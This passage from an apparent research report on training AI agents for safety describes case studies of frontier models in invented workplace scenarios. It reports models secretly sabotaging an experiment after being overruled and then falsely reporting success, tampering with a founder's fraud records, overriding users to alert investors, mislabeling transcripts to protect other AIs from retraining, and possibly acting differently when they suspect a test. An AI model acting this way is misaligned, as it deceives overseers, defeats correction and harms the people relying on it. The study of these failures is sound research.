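After further training, the benefit over using a public set of preference pairs was small. The rate of harmful answers was 71% instead of 75% for Mistral, 84% instead of 87% for Alpaca, and 46% instead of 49% for Vicuna. Mistral had given harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests right after preference training, so it lost almost all of its safety. An Alpaca model had written the public pairs too, so Alpaca's gain probably comes more from how the answers were selected than from who wrote them.

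Some evidence suggests that safe behavior lasts longer with other training methods. In the distillation experiments by Shang and colleagues, safety survived mathematics training better when the student had learned from its own text. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that harmful fine-tuning also did less to erode the beneficial traits that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning.

All these retention results come from chat models. An agent's equivalent of a stock refusal could be a fixed confirmation, such as "This action is irreversible. Do you approve?", at every risky step. To apply the remedy, a developer could return to the context before the deletion, sample many next steps, and prefer a safe one that mentions whose archive it is. That step would depend on the situation and sound like the agent, but nobody has tested whether the behavior would survive later training.

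### Frontier models in unfamiliar situations

Training on corrected runs covers hazards that someone has already found. EffectWorld's agents learned to confirm destructive calls, but the habit only partly transferred to unseen tools. Anthropic's broader audits found problems in a model that had nearly stopped blackmailing people in the familiar test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in the strongest models of the time. They invented workplace scenarios, had an AI auditor play them out, and ran the main ones 20 times per model.

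In one scenario, an AI company's research agent has objected to an experiment on AI welfare grounds, and its managers have overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so the experiment would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the change only when a colleague asked direct questions. In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup asks a laptop agent to tidy up records that reveal a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. The counts in the table are out of 20 runs.

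| Model | Interfered with the experiment openly | Interfered secretly | Tampered with the founder's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted each scenario until it produced failures in a few particular models. They do show two opposite faults, which are doing what a user wants when it is wrong and overriding people without permission. GPT-5.5 did both in the fraud scenario, altering the records in some runs and using the founder's laptop to warn the investors in another. Lynch and colleagues think refusing to help is safer. A correction that only teaches an agent to prevent harm could make it more likely to override people, so in the corrected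 step of such a run, the agent should decline and explain why, without contacting anyone.

The case studies do not trace these failures to any training method, so they can't show whether training on edited runs caused or would prevent them.

One of the case studies is relevant to how developers make such data. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions in 18 transcripts. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds in all of them. When the prompt said that transcripts labeled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models out of such behavior, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of its answers. When the prompt said this about "compliant" transcripts instead, the rate fell to 17%. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 74% and 3%.

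A critic that picks out unsafe runs for editing could distort the training data in the same way. The transcripts concerned AI welfare and mass surveillance, which Claude models tend to treat as moral issues, so a critic is less likely to mislabel a run in which an agent deletes an archive. A stricter definition of the labels lowered Mythos Preview's error rate to 7%, but the model gave no valid label in 76% of cases, mostly because it declined to judge. A missing label is much better than a wrong one, because a person can review the unlabeled run.

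### When the agent suspects a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, which would make its score a poor guide to deployment. Suppose an agent acts safely in 99% of the runs it takes for tests and in 80% of the rest. If it recognizes 60% of test runs but mistakes only 5% of real ones for tests, it scores

$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.80 \approx 91\%$$

on the test and is safe about 81% of the time in use.

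A model that suspects it's being tested doesn't always behave better. In the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. With so few runs, that difference is too small to show that suspicion changed what it did. Gemini also sabotaged more often than any other model, and Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that it did both because it recognized the scenario as artificial.

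Splitting the results this way is still a useful check on an agent trained with edited runs, because a large difference between the groups would be a warning. A small difference is less conclusive, since a model can recognize a test without saying so. An agent trained only in one tidy simulated office may also be careful only in places that look like it. Tests in copies of real working environments, with ordinary clutter and no obvious temptation, would be more likely to reveal this.
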